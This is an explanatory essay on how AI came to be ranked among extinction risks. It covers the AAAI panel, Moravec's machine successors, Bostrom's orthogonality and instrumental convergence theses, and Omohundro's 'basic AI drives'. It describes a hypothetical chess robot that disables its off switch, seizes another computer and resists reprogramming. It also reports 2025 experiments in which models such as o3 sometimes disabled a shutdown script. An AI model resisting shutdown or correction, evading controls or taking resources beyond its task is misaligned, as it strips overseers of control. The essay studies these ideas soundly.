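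Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that had studied these questions wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The New York Times nevertheless titled its July 2009 article, which AAAI lists among the press coverage, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

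The chairs' interim report gives the panel's conclusion but hardly any of its reasoning. The slow pace of research was a good reason not to hurry, but it does not show that people would keep control of a much more capable machine. The members also complained that novelists, film-makers and futurists dwelt on extreme outcomes. That was true, but the argument for an intelligence explosion came from Good, a mathematician. The panel had reviewed earlier writing on the explosion, and some members thought researchers still needed to define the term better, so it is odd that the panel was confident it would not happen.

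The panel was more cautious about deliberate misuse. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used advances in AI maliciously, but they recommended research on defences before there was any evidence of such attempts. The same reasoning supports early research on loss of control. The panel partly accepted this, despite its more dismissive forecast, and wanted better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do.

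It is unclear how much weight the members' opinion deserved. They knew better than anyone what programs could do in 2009, but people learn to forecast well by finding out quickly whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts machines decades ahead can do that. The members also had a stake in the conclusion, as did the physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider. Peter noted Posner's broader view that scientists tend to dismiss concerns about harm from their own research, which could also apply to AI researchers.

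The panel's verdict does not necessarily contradict the 2008 survey, in which superintelligent AI ranked joint first among extinction risks, at 5 percent. The chairs put no number on "low likelihood", and someone who gives such an extinction a 5 percent chance thinks it probably won't happen and might well call herself sceptical.

The book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, along with two replies. One was by Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, who thought the panel's views reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come before long, perhaps from neuroscience. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were possible and ask how long people would be able to control them, and he warned that dismissing the idea could prove "a historical mistake of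 epic proportions". Arel had no more evidence about dates than the panel did, but his argument requires only a reasonable chance that the machines would arrive and that preparation would help.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and computers was important, and thought it the best way to secure a good outcome. He also saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because he expected more and more people to join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. This is a reason for low urgency, but it assumes that those people will join before superhuman machines are built.

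In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel generally saw a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Members had felt that the warnings, which came from outside the field of AI, were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

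## Whether replacement by intelligent machines counted as a catastrophe

Some AI researchers did not want to stop machines from displacing people, because they saw the machines as humanity's heirs. Leslie had noticed this attitude in 1996, and it can change where AI ranks in a catalogue of disasters. Suppose three writers all give nuclear war a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and give machines a 20 percent chance of replacing everyone. One counts any replacement as a disaster, so she ranks AI well above nuclear war. Another expects the machines to build a splendid civilisation in three cases out of four and counts only the rest, which puts AI level with nuclear war at 5 percent. The third is sure the machines would do well and leaves AI off the list. All three consider replacement equally likely, so their rankings differ only because they disagree about whether it would be bad.

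### Moravec's mind children

Moravec, the roboticist whose work Joy had cited, made the best-known case for welcoming replacement in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he began with evolution. For billions of years living things passed on information through genes, and then learning and language let people pass on much more, much faster. He expected machines to carry on this cultural inheritance without the limits of biology, and called them humanity's "artificial progeny". *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 text in which Moravec wrote that people could take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants.

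Moravec did not think replacement by intelligent machines was far off. Computers needed about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the human retina. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied the retina figure by 10,000, as a compromise, and got ten trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every 20 years. At that rate a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

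Moravec thought people who did not want to be left behind could join the machines. He imagined a robot surgeon who scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to imitate it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and feels no difference. The surgeon then removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

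*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) predicted that by about 2050 robots would do all the work, and taxes on automated companies would pay people a pension from birth. Moravec called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up the legal rights of a human and leave Earth, with enough money to set up a home in space.

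In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile of him for Wired, Moravec predicted that machines in space would outgrow those on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. He did not expect humanity to last long after that, but he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". When Platt called this a demise, Moravec disagreed, saying the robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He also expected the machines to take an interest in their origins and re-create human civilisation in a simulation, down to the atoms.

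The comparison with children suits the long retirement better than the takeover, because parents usually die of old age and their children do not kill them. Even a painless takeover would kill everyone alive at the time, unless they had already moved their minds into machines or the simulated copies counted as the same people.

Moravec also saw replacement as protection against other hazards. He told Platt that sooner or later an ice age, an unstable sun, an incurable disease or a large comet would be too much for humans to deal with, and that people could survive such things by changing themselves completely. If Moravec had written a catalogue of risks, he might therefore have listed AI among the remedies. He gave his picture of the future at least a 50 percent chance, while Leslie put the chance of extinction from all causes within five centuries at 40 percent in his article and 30 percent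 in his book. Moravec may well have thought it more likely than Leslie did that humans would disappear, and he saw no reason to prevent it.

Not everyone shared his cheerfulness. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Critics could object to replacement for different reasons. They might doubt that the machines would be conscious or have good values, or they might think that losing humanity would be bad even if the machines were conscious and had good values.

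### Whether the machines would be conscious

Leslie objected that it was "far from clear" that computers would ever be truly conscious, however clever they became, and that without consciousness they could not have lives worth living. Unconscious machines might compose symphonies and settle the galaxy, but none of it would be good for anyone. If Leslie was right, replacement by such machines would be as bad as an asteroid that killed everyone.

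The objection does not apply to conscious machines. In the same article, Leslie attacked ethical theories on which "the extinction of all intelligent life would be no tragedy", so he seems to have cared about all intelligent life, not only human beings. If someone had convinced him that computers could be happy, he would have needed another reason to oppose the researchers who wanted computers to take over.

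Moravec largely avoided the question. He told Platt that a robot with a good understanding of psychology could act as if it were conscious and say that it was, and that nobody could prove it wrong. But he also expected manufacturers to program robots to say they were conscious. Such a robot would say this whether or not it was true, so its claim would not be evidence either way.

The surgeon story is a better argument. If replacing one layer of the brain makes no difference to the patient, and neither does replacing the next, it is hard to say at which layer consciousness would disappear. Moravec had used a similar argument in high school, about replacing neurons one at a time. The weakness is that the patient uses her brain to report what she feels, and the program does exactly what the missing tissue would have done, so she would say she felt no difference even if her consciousness were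 fading. The argument also applies only to copies of human brains, so it gives no reason to think a robot designed from scratch would be conscious.

Doubt about consciousness matters more because replacement would be permanent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the machines are conscious, and that their future is worth three times as much as a human one if they are and nothing if they are not. Replacing everyone immediately is then worth 1.5 human futures on average, which looks better than carrying on as humans. But if people first find out whether the machines are conscious, and let them take over only if they are, the average is 2. Leslie's doubt is therefore a good reason to wait even for someone who finds Moravec's future attractive, provided that people can eventually answer the question and will still be able to choose.

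### Whether the machines would have good values

Moravec expected robots to learn their goals and methods from people. In 1994 he proposed building laws into the robots with small programs that would reward some outcomes and penalise others, so that a robot would enjoy obeying. Law-abiding companies would also have instructions to act together against any that broke the rules. He described superintelligence as "too dangerous for Earth" if it could grow freely, so he wanted to send it into space.

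These safeguards would be weakest in space, where the machines would be strongest. Moravec expected companies there to lose touch with Earth when their parent firms failed, and to rewrite themselves without any direction from human voters. He thought they would stay decent because they would live a very long time and remember everyone they dealt with, so they would benefit from a good reputation. That gives machines a reason to be honest with one another, but a much weaker reason to be kind to humans who have nothing to trade. In the same paper he wrote that competitors would probably eat anyone who fell behind, and that this might be the usual fate of people who left Earth too late.

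Moravec has since given up part of this plan. According to a Chinese article about a recent interview with him, 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he thinks AI has roughly kept to his schedule but that he was wrong about how people would build it. He had expected engineers to write each function, whereas modern neural networks develop their abilities from data. People therefore cannot write the rules directly into them, and he doubts that anyone can control them. He still regards replacement as a natural succession, not an evil, although he accepts that it might end in an Oedipal conflict, with the children turning on their parents. He kept this view after losing his main reason to trust the machines, so it probably never depended much on their being kind to humans.

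In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), an essay for The New Atlantis, the political scientist Charles Rubin criticised Moravec and others he called "extinctionists". He doubted that human values would survive in intelligent machines, though he did not argue that such machines were impossible, since he thought both sides were speculating about that. People keep traces of their reptile ancestors because natural evolution builds new parts on top of old ones, he argued, but machines that redesigned themselves could discard whatever they liked. They might not keep enough human love or curiosity to want to bring back the dead. Rubin also asked why the machines would treat people as parents, as Moravec expected, rather than as prey.

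Rubin may have claimed too much here, because if nobody can guess what such machines would want, nobody can predict that they would hunt people. But his argument does not depend on the machines being hostile. Moravec's happy ending requires them to have a particular kind of affection for humans, and most of the other goals they might have would not include it.

### Whether losing humanity would be bad in itself

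Even if the machines would be conscious, happy and kind, there is still disagreement, partly about what "human extinction" means. Torres, who wrote a history of the field with Beard, points out that "human" can mean our own species, or our species together with any descendants it might have. If machines count as descendants, *Homo sapiens* could disappear forever without human extinction. Torres uses "final human extinction" for an ending that leaves no successors. Moravec could sincerely say that he opposed final extinction while looking forward to the end of his own species.

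Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if machines killed billions of people, even if the machines were admirable. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad if people disappeared peacefully, by choosing to have no children or by moving their minds into computers.

Some, following Derek Parfit, think human extinction would be a catastrophe because the world would lose all the happiness and all the scientific, artistic and moral progress that lay ahead. Torres disagrees, because nobody would be left to suffer the loss, and thinks extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. The two views conflict over a voluntary extinction that leaves the Earth empty, but they come much closer to agreeing if happy machines take over. The machines could supply the happiness and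 progress that Parfit's followers wanted to protect, and Torres would have no objection if the process were peaceful and voluntary. Anyone who still thinks such a replacement would be a catastrophe must believe that humans matter in some way that equally happy successors could not make up for.

Rubin argued that love, courage and charity are inseparable from human limits and mortality, and that intelligence is only one human quality, so there is no reason to maximise it at the expense of the rest. He retold a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies, is offered his heart's desire in the world to come, and asks to go on being a carter.

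Rubin also denied that people could survive by becoming machines. Moravec thought that a person was a pattern of activity and that the rest of the body was "jelly". Rubin replied that a mind with perfect memory, new senses and a different experience of time would have little in common with the person it came from. The nearest comparison he could find was an adult and the baby she cannot remember being. Moravec had partly conceded the point in a passage that Rubin quoted. He wrote that people who had become machines would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to stay competitive, and would "die bit by bit" until their old memories and interests were gone.

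One of Rubin's examples supports Moravec's position as much as Rubin's own. Rubin wrote that the large-eyed lemur among our distant ancestors could not have imagined a good human life, and that our world would terrify it. He meant that people are in no better position to judge a world of machines. But hardly anyone thinks the replacement of such animals by humans was a catastrophe, so a future can be frightening and incomprehensible to its predecessors and still be good.

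Rubin was more convincing about evolution. Moravec wrote as though people had to accept the next stage, but Rubin saw nothing in evolutionary theory that obliges a species to commit suicide.

### What Bostrom's definition protects

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens*. Machines that people built would also have originated on Earth, so if they counted as intelligent life and fulfilled its potential, they could replace every human being without causing an existential disaster. The table shows how the definition and his four categories seem to apply to several possible futures.

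| Future | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone and then break down | Bang |
| One machine survives and pursues a pointless goal | Bang or shriek |
| People survive but never become anything more than human | Crunch |
| Machine minds slowly lose consciousness | Whimper |
| Conscious machines replace people and flourish | Possibly no existential disaster |

The lone machine is difficult to classify. Bostrom listed a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device as a bang, meaning the extinction of intelligent life from Earth. Yet the machine is intelligent, came from Earth and is still running. He may have thought that a calculating device was not alive, or that it did not matter. A single calculator hardly fits his idea of a posthuman society either. But if it was advanced enough to count as a form of posthumanity, as his footnote on superintelligence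 allows, the result would be a shriek. Bostrom did not explain how to tell whether such a case was a bang or a shriek.

Unconscious successors are easier to classify if they arise gradually. In the appendix on evolution, Bostrom warned that the activities that succeed in the future "may not even be associated with any consciousness". Leslie feared that machines would never be conscious, but in Bostrom's version they might start out conscious and lose it because it gives them no competitive advantage. This would count as a whimper, since almost everything people value would be gone even if the economy was still growing.

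The classification therefore depends on what is valuable. Bostrom wrote that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He applied similar reasoning to bangs. He thought that humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. Somebody who shared Moravec's values could use the same argument to take peaceful replacement off the list.

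Bostrom also considered giving special weight to people who are already alive, many of whom want to become posthuman. Any transition that came too late for nearly all of them would then be a shriek. Even a smooth transition 80 years away would qualify unless medicine could keep people alive, or preserve them, until then. He gave the death rate as 150,000 people a day, which adds up to about 4.4 billion over 80 years. By this standard, a takeover that killed everyone would be an existential disaster however well the machines did afterwards. A long delay in building the machines would also be one if nothing else could make people posthuman in time. Bostrom called the underlying question a "profound" problem about value and did not try to solve it.

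Bostrom's definition is closer to Moravec's view than to Rubin's on one point. Rubin wanted people to go on living within human limits for as long as they could. If everyone did so permanently, Bostrom would have called it a crunch, because humanity would never have reached its potential. Under his definition, a successful replacement by machines might not have been a disaster.

Bostrom (2009) kept the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in the definition of existential risk. He later rewrote the second half to protect the potential for "desirable future development", which makes the value judgement explicit without specifying what is desirable.

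His 2002 ranking, which placed AI fourth, covers only sudden extinctions of intelligent life, so it leaves out any future in which good machines replace people. A writer who wanted to protect *Homo sapiens* would have had to add those futures to the total for AI, and also count genetic engineering that turned people into a new species, even if everyone involved welcomed the change.

### Joy, Posner and Rees

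Joy had read Moravec, but wrote in his Wired essay that the robots would "in no sense be our children" and that people who moved their minds into machines might well lose their humanity. He therefore saw replacement as a loss even if everybody chose it. This helps to explain why robots shared the top of his list even though some of the futures he described involved no violence.

Posner considered only hostile or indifferent robots. His estimate of the cost of extinction counted only human lives, so it would have been the same for replacement by contented robots as for an asteroid that left the Earth lifeless. If he had given any value to the robots' lives, the estimate for replacement would have been lower.

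Rees's view is less clear. In 2003 he listed changes to human character among the new dangers, which suggests that he did not want people to turn into something else soon. But he also hoped that life would spread through the cosmos, and in 2008 he wrote calmly of a post-human era that might be only centuries away. The title of his 2015 article, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, is close to Moravec's forecast. Rees seems to have worried less about whether humans would eventually have successors than about a disaster this century that would prevent them from having any.

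## Arguments that AI differs in kind from the other hazards

Moravec and Posner disagreed about whether intelligent machines would make good successors, but both thought that such machines could displace humanity by outthinking it, which no asteroid, virus or bomb could do. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, his chapter for the Oxford volume, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that AI could both destroy humanity and protect it from the other hazards. Bostrom and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine might do harm even if nobody had given it a harmful goal.

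### Intelligence as the source of other technologies

In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) answered people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun by replying that guns are a product of intelligence. Early humans had poor claws and no armour, but they defeated lions and wolves by inventing weapons. A machine much more intelligent than people might overpower us in a similar way. It might also use the bombs, germs and replicators that the catalogues list as separate hazards.

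Yudkowsky thought people underestimated intelligence because they think of differences between humans, among whom a brilliant professor may earn far less than a company director. But both are far more intelligent than a chimpanzee, which could not run a company. Charm and strategy also come from the brain, so a superintelligent machine could be better than people at persuasion as well as mathematics.

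An AI could also think much faster than a human. Signals in the brain travel at no more than 150 metres a second, about one two-millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky saw no physical obstacle to a mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and about 19,500 years of it in a week. In his example, a machine starts by working out how proteins fold and builds molecular nanotechnology within that week. He said that he had imagined this route, and he expected a real machine to think of a better one.

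The weak point is that thinking cannot always replace experiments. A mind with 19,500 years to reflect on a new germ might still have to wait for infected animals to fall ill. Yudkowsky answered that a fast mind would concentrate on finding the quickest way to build fast tools, such as molecular machines, which can work far faster than human hands. This makes a short delay plausible, but it doesn't show that a week would be enough. However, a machine might not need new science, since people have already built nuclear weapons and laboratories that make DNA to order.

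AI is harder to rank separately from the other hazards if a machine could use them. If a badly programmed machine destroyed the biosphere with replicators, the disaster could belong under AI or nanotechnology. Bostrom's 2002 entry on the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology describes a malicious person, so he would probably have counted this disaster under superintelligence. Counting it under both would overstate the total risk.

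### An opponent that plans ahead

Unlike a virus, a superintelligent machine might learn of a plan to stop it and act first. Yudkowsky therefore thought that designers should not rely on monitoring or rewriting such a machine against its will, or on superior military force. He thought the only indispensable protection was a machine that did not want to hurt people.

People would find it hard to prepare for the machine's particular moves. Yudkowsky compared the problem to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict the destination. Similarly, people might have good reason to expect the machine to get past their defences without knowing which defence would fail.

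In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) considered how engineers might stop a machine from improving itself. They could block its access to its own code, but if improving itself served its goals, it would look for a way around the barrier. They could make it averse to changing its code, but it might then build a second program to do the work, or add a new layer on top of the old code and change only that.

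Other hazards can adapt too. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and terrorists change their plans when governments tighten security. But Omohundro argued that natural selection removes only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas a machine that examined its own design could look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet.

The comparison with terrorists is harder to answer, because terrorists also plan ahead. A machine about as clever as a human general would be a fairly ordinary enemy, and Bostrom had already dismissed the danger of a conventional war against such robots. The difference matters only if the machine plans much better than the people trying to stop it.

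### Why survivors might not be safe

In the conclusion to his chapter, Yudkowsky observed that there is "a large gap between almost extinct, and extinct". He was writing about extinction in general, but the gap helps explain why AI might differ from other hazards. Most disasters weaken as they kill people. A germ runs out of people to infect, and a nuclear war ends when nobody can launch any more missiles. A machine that had killed most of humanity would be no weaker for it, and would still have whatever goal had led it to kill them.

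Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggested that a superintelligent machine might not spare survivors, because they could threaten its plans and their bodies and surroundings would contain useful matter. He thought that even a machine that cared only about one small region of space might gather resources far beyond it, to build defences and to run computers that could improve its plans. This would take few resources if the machine had a spacecraft able to copy itself, since it would have to build and launch only one.

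A machine that had already defeated humanity might ignore a few thousand people in Antarctica, because they would pose little threat and contain very little matter. But it could kill them without looking for them, for example by covering the Earth with machinery that blocked the sun. Even if they survived, they would probably never regain control of their future. Under Bostrom's definition, that would still be an existential disaster, though not an extinction.

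Grey goo might also leave no survivors, since replicators that consumed the whole biosphere would consume the food supply. Persistence therefore distinguishes AI from nuclear war and disease better than from nanotechnology.

### From capability to motive

A machine's ability to kill everyone does not show that it would choose to. Yudkowsky called the mistake of inferring motive from ability the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligent machine could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that does not mean the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. He argued that people who fear AI will wipe out humanity and people who expect it to cure diseases must both explain why a machine would choose to do what they predict.

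People often guess what an AI would want by imagining what a human would want. Yudkowsky's example was the cover of an old science fiction magazine, on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had presumably not asked why an alien would find a woman attractive. Yudkowsky thought that people made the same mistake about machines, and that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

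The habit of imagining machines as human seems hard to break. Yudkowsky described a 1996 study in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they still gave the computer human limitations. They did so less than people who had heard the same stories about God.

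A machine may not have human feelings. This is a reason to doubt stories about resentful robots, but also to doubt that a machine would be grateful to its makers or share their sense of right and wrong. Omohundro and Bostrom tried to predict how machines would behave without assuming that the machines had human feelings.

### The independence of goals and intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A superintelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

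Bostrom's orthogonality thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple machine might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis claims only that other combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but Bostrom also thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that calculates the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

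Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily discover what is morally right and act on it. It might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral truths, or it might grasp them but have a stronger desire for something else. He did not have to settle whether moral truths exist, because he was asking what a machine could do, not whether it would be fully rational in every sense.

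### Harm without malice

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume the following February, Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He pointed out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

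Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some subgoals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five such subgoals and said when each might not apply.

| Subgoal | Why it is widely useful | When it might not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
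| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with another goal would not finish the job | Changing the goal would make a promise more credible |
| Greater intelligence | The agent makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more | Development costs more than it is worth |
| More resources | Almost any project can use matter and energy | Rivals already control the resources |

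Omohundro's chess robot shows how such subgoals can follow from a harmless goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, but there is a 10 percent chance that its owners will unplug it before it plays any. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. If it spends five games' worth of time disabling the switch, it can expect 995, so it disables the switch.

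Other plans follow from the same calculation. If taking over a second computer would raise the total to 1,500 wins, the robot has a reason to do so, whoever owns the computer. If its owners plan to reprogram it to play draughts, it can expect no more chess wins after the change, so it has a reason to stop them. The robot's goal gives no weight to what its owners want, so it has these reasons even though it does not fear death or dislike its owners.

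Unlike Posner's rebellious robots, which would give up the goals their makers chose, the chess robot causes trouble by keeping its goal. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect machines to keep their goals even if they could rewrite their own code. He said he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him enjoy murder, because he did not currently want people to die.

The two dangers call for different precautions. Engineers might prevent a rebellion by building machines that never reflect on their own position or resent it. That would not make the chess robot safe, because it would still have a reason to resist being unplugged if it understood that it cannot win games while it is off.

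### How far the chess robot can be trusted as a guide

Ordinary chess programs do not try to avoid being unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) explains that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities that its designers told it to search. A chess program searches only positions on the board, and more computing power would let it search more of them without extending the search to ways of staying plugged in. This is a good answer to worries about Deep Blue, but a much weaker one for a robot that can make plans about its surroundings, which is the kind of robot Omohundro's argument requires.

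Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that instrumental convergence treats machines too much like living things, which evolved to survive. Bostrom had anticipated part of this, arguing that a machine might place no value on its own survival but would still try to survive if that helped it achieve something else. The article's better objection is that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. If "win games until someone tells you to stop" were a robot's real goal, stopping on command would count as success. Omohundro could agree, since he thought careful design could counteract drives such as self-preservation. The remaining disagreement would mainly be about how hard that design is.

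Even a modest goal might not make a machine safe. Bostrom considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. Each check would reduce the chance of error a little more, for example from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and then to 0.01 percent, so the machine might keep acquiring resources to carry out more checks. But this happens only if checking uses up nothing that the machine values. A small penalty for using electricity would eventually make it stop.

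In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated two claims in Omohundro's paper. They thought he had shown convincingly that an AI could develop these drives (the weak claim), but that he needed further assumptions to show that almost any advanced AI very probably would (the strong claim). Yudkowsky's chapter urged readers not to generalise about all possible minds, which is another reason for caution about the strong claim. Bostrom's thesis is easier to defend because it refers only to "many intelligent agents".

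Armstrong and his co-authors tested the thesis against humans, who are intelligent, though many turn down powerful careers or make no effort to become more rational. A commenter on the article replied that giving up some intelligence for pleasure does not count against the thesis. They argued that intelligence is supposed to be useful for getting other things, and people who spend their savings on a holiday have not shown that money is useless. The reply is fair, but it means we can predict less from the thesis. If an agent may give up power whenever it prefers something else, we have to know its goals before we can tell how much power it will seek.

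Omohundro also expected machines to become more consistent over time. In his talk he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay a dollar for each move to a city she prefers, she can spend three dollars and end up where she started. He thought a self-improving machine would remove such weaknesses and come to maximise expected utility, choosing whatever gives the best average result by its own standards. Armstrong and colleagues answered that people have inconsistent preferences and rarely lose much money this way, so a machine might not remove every inconsistency. It might even keep some deliberately, to avoid losing values it had failed to write down.

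A 2012 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions observes that Bostrom defended two theses but left implicit a third that his argument needs, which is that some of the subgoals, such as seeking resources, would be harmful in practice. A company also seeks resources, but it usually gets them by trading. Bostrom accepted that a machine might cooperate while that was the best way to reach its goal, but he warned that its behaviour could change at once if destroying humanity would work better.

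Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, focused on machines that might defeat humanity but could not be sure of it. The chance of losing gives such a machine less reason to start a conflict. If the chess robot has a 20 percent chance of being caught at the switch and unplugged for good, it can expect only 796 wins from disabling the switch and 900 from doing nothing, so it would leave the switch alone. This is reassuring about weak machines, but it also means that a machine's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

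Experiments on language models in 2025 gave the weak claim some support. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models simple mathematical problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in a similar test that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models may therefore have been trying to complete a task under ambiguous instructions rather than to survive for its own sake. But the chess robot also resists shutdown only to complete its task. The experiments do not show how often a much more capable machine would resist.

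### A remedy for the other hazards

Yudkowsky put both "positive" and "negative" in the title of his chapter because he thought AI might be humanity's best hope of surviving the other risks. He compared humanity to a person who never ages but would still die in an accident eventually. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would have to keep its total risk of extinction below about 1 in 1.4 million a year. He doubted that human institutions could manage this, since the Cold War powers had avoided nuclear war but had come close to it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

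He thought only minds more intelligent than humans could make the world safe enough, but he also called the challenge of creating them "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave the prevention of disease and nuclear disaster as examples of how AI might help.

Like Bostrom in 2002, Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, but only AI with safe goals. Nanotechnology would probably make computers much more powerful, which would let people build an AI by brute force without understanding how it worked, but it would not help them give the AI safe goals. For the same reason, he considered faster computers in general a disadvantage.

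Other dangerous technologies can also protect people. Genetic engineering leads to vaccines as well as weapons, and Bostrom had suggested that medical nanotechnology might one day end the fear of biological attack. AI is unusual mainly in how many hazards it might help with. A superintelligent machine might be able to deal with asteroids as well as disease, but only if it had the right goals. Giving it those goals is also necessary to prevent AI itself from being a danger.

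The possible benefits also affect AI's priority more than its rank. If the other hazards carried a 20 percent risk of extinction and a safe machine would remove all of it, building the machine would improve humanity's chances only if the risk of it killing everyone was below 20 percent. The benefits might therefore justify taking a 10 percent risk without reducing it.

### One machine and a sudden leap

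The case for treating AI separately is strongest if one machine becomes far more capable than people and other machines before anyone can react. Yudkowsky thought such a leap was likely and compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. They added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and nothing dramatic happened until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split.

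He thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average, a single one produces about 1,700 in all before progress stops. If the average is 1.0006, progress can continue indefinitely. A tiny difference in the machine's ability could therefore determine whether an intelligence explosion happens.

But crossing the threshold does not by itself make the explosion fast. At 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. That takes roughly 20 minutes if a round lasts a second, but 96 years if a round lasts a month because each improvement requires experiments or new computer chips. Yudkowsky's comparison explains how slow progress could suddenly speed up, but it does not show that machines would improve themselves every second rather than every month.

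Yudkowsky also defended the assumption of a large leap as a precaution. A safety method that works for a sudden leap will probably also work for slow progress, while one that depends on years of warning could fail completely in a sudden leap. This is a good reason to prepare for a leap, though not evidence that one will happen. Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated the subject at book length without agreeing.

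If progress were slow, many machines might reach similar abilities at about the same time. People could then use some of them to watch the others, as Drexler had proposed. Bostrom's argument for unlimited expansion applied mainly to a machine with no serious rivals, and he said competition would complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understood. But competition would not necessarily protect people, because several machines with different goals could divide the Earth's resources among themselves and leave nothing for humans.

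It is also unclear how many advanced machines would pursue goals in the way the argument requires. Armstrong and his co-authors pointed out that any series of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function is complicated enough. A machine that switches itself off every day at noon maximises a function that rewards doing so. Calling a machine a utility maximiser therefore does not show that it will protect itself. It will do so only if it has a goal that it can achieve better by staying on.

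### Replicators, attackers and probability

Joy treated self-copying as a danger shared by AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, and engineered organisms can also evolve. But replicators and germs cannot predict what their opponents will do next, as an AI might. Bostrom noted that engineers could design replicators that would almost certainly stop working if they mutated, and a replicator would not look for a way around that safeguard.

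A human attacker can supply the foresight that a germ lacks. Someone who releases a germ can choose the place and time, study the planned response and prepare a second germ that resists the vaccine. Deliberate misuse of biotechnology or nanotechnology therefore resembles hostile AI more than an accident does. Unlike a hostile AI, however, human attackers are no more intelligent than the defenders, and most of them want some people to survive.

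A hazard can differ in kind from the others and still be very unlikely. Vacuum decay would leave no survivors, and no countermeasure could stop it, yet physicists consider it extremely improbable. AI's unusual features matter very little if its chance of killing everyone is 1 in a billion, but if the chance is 5 percent, AI is a far greater danger than vacuum decay.

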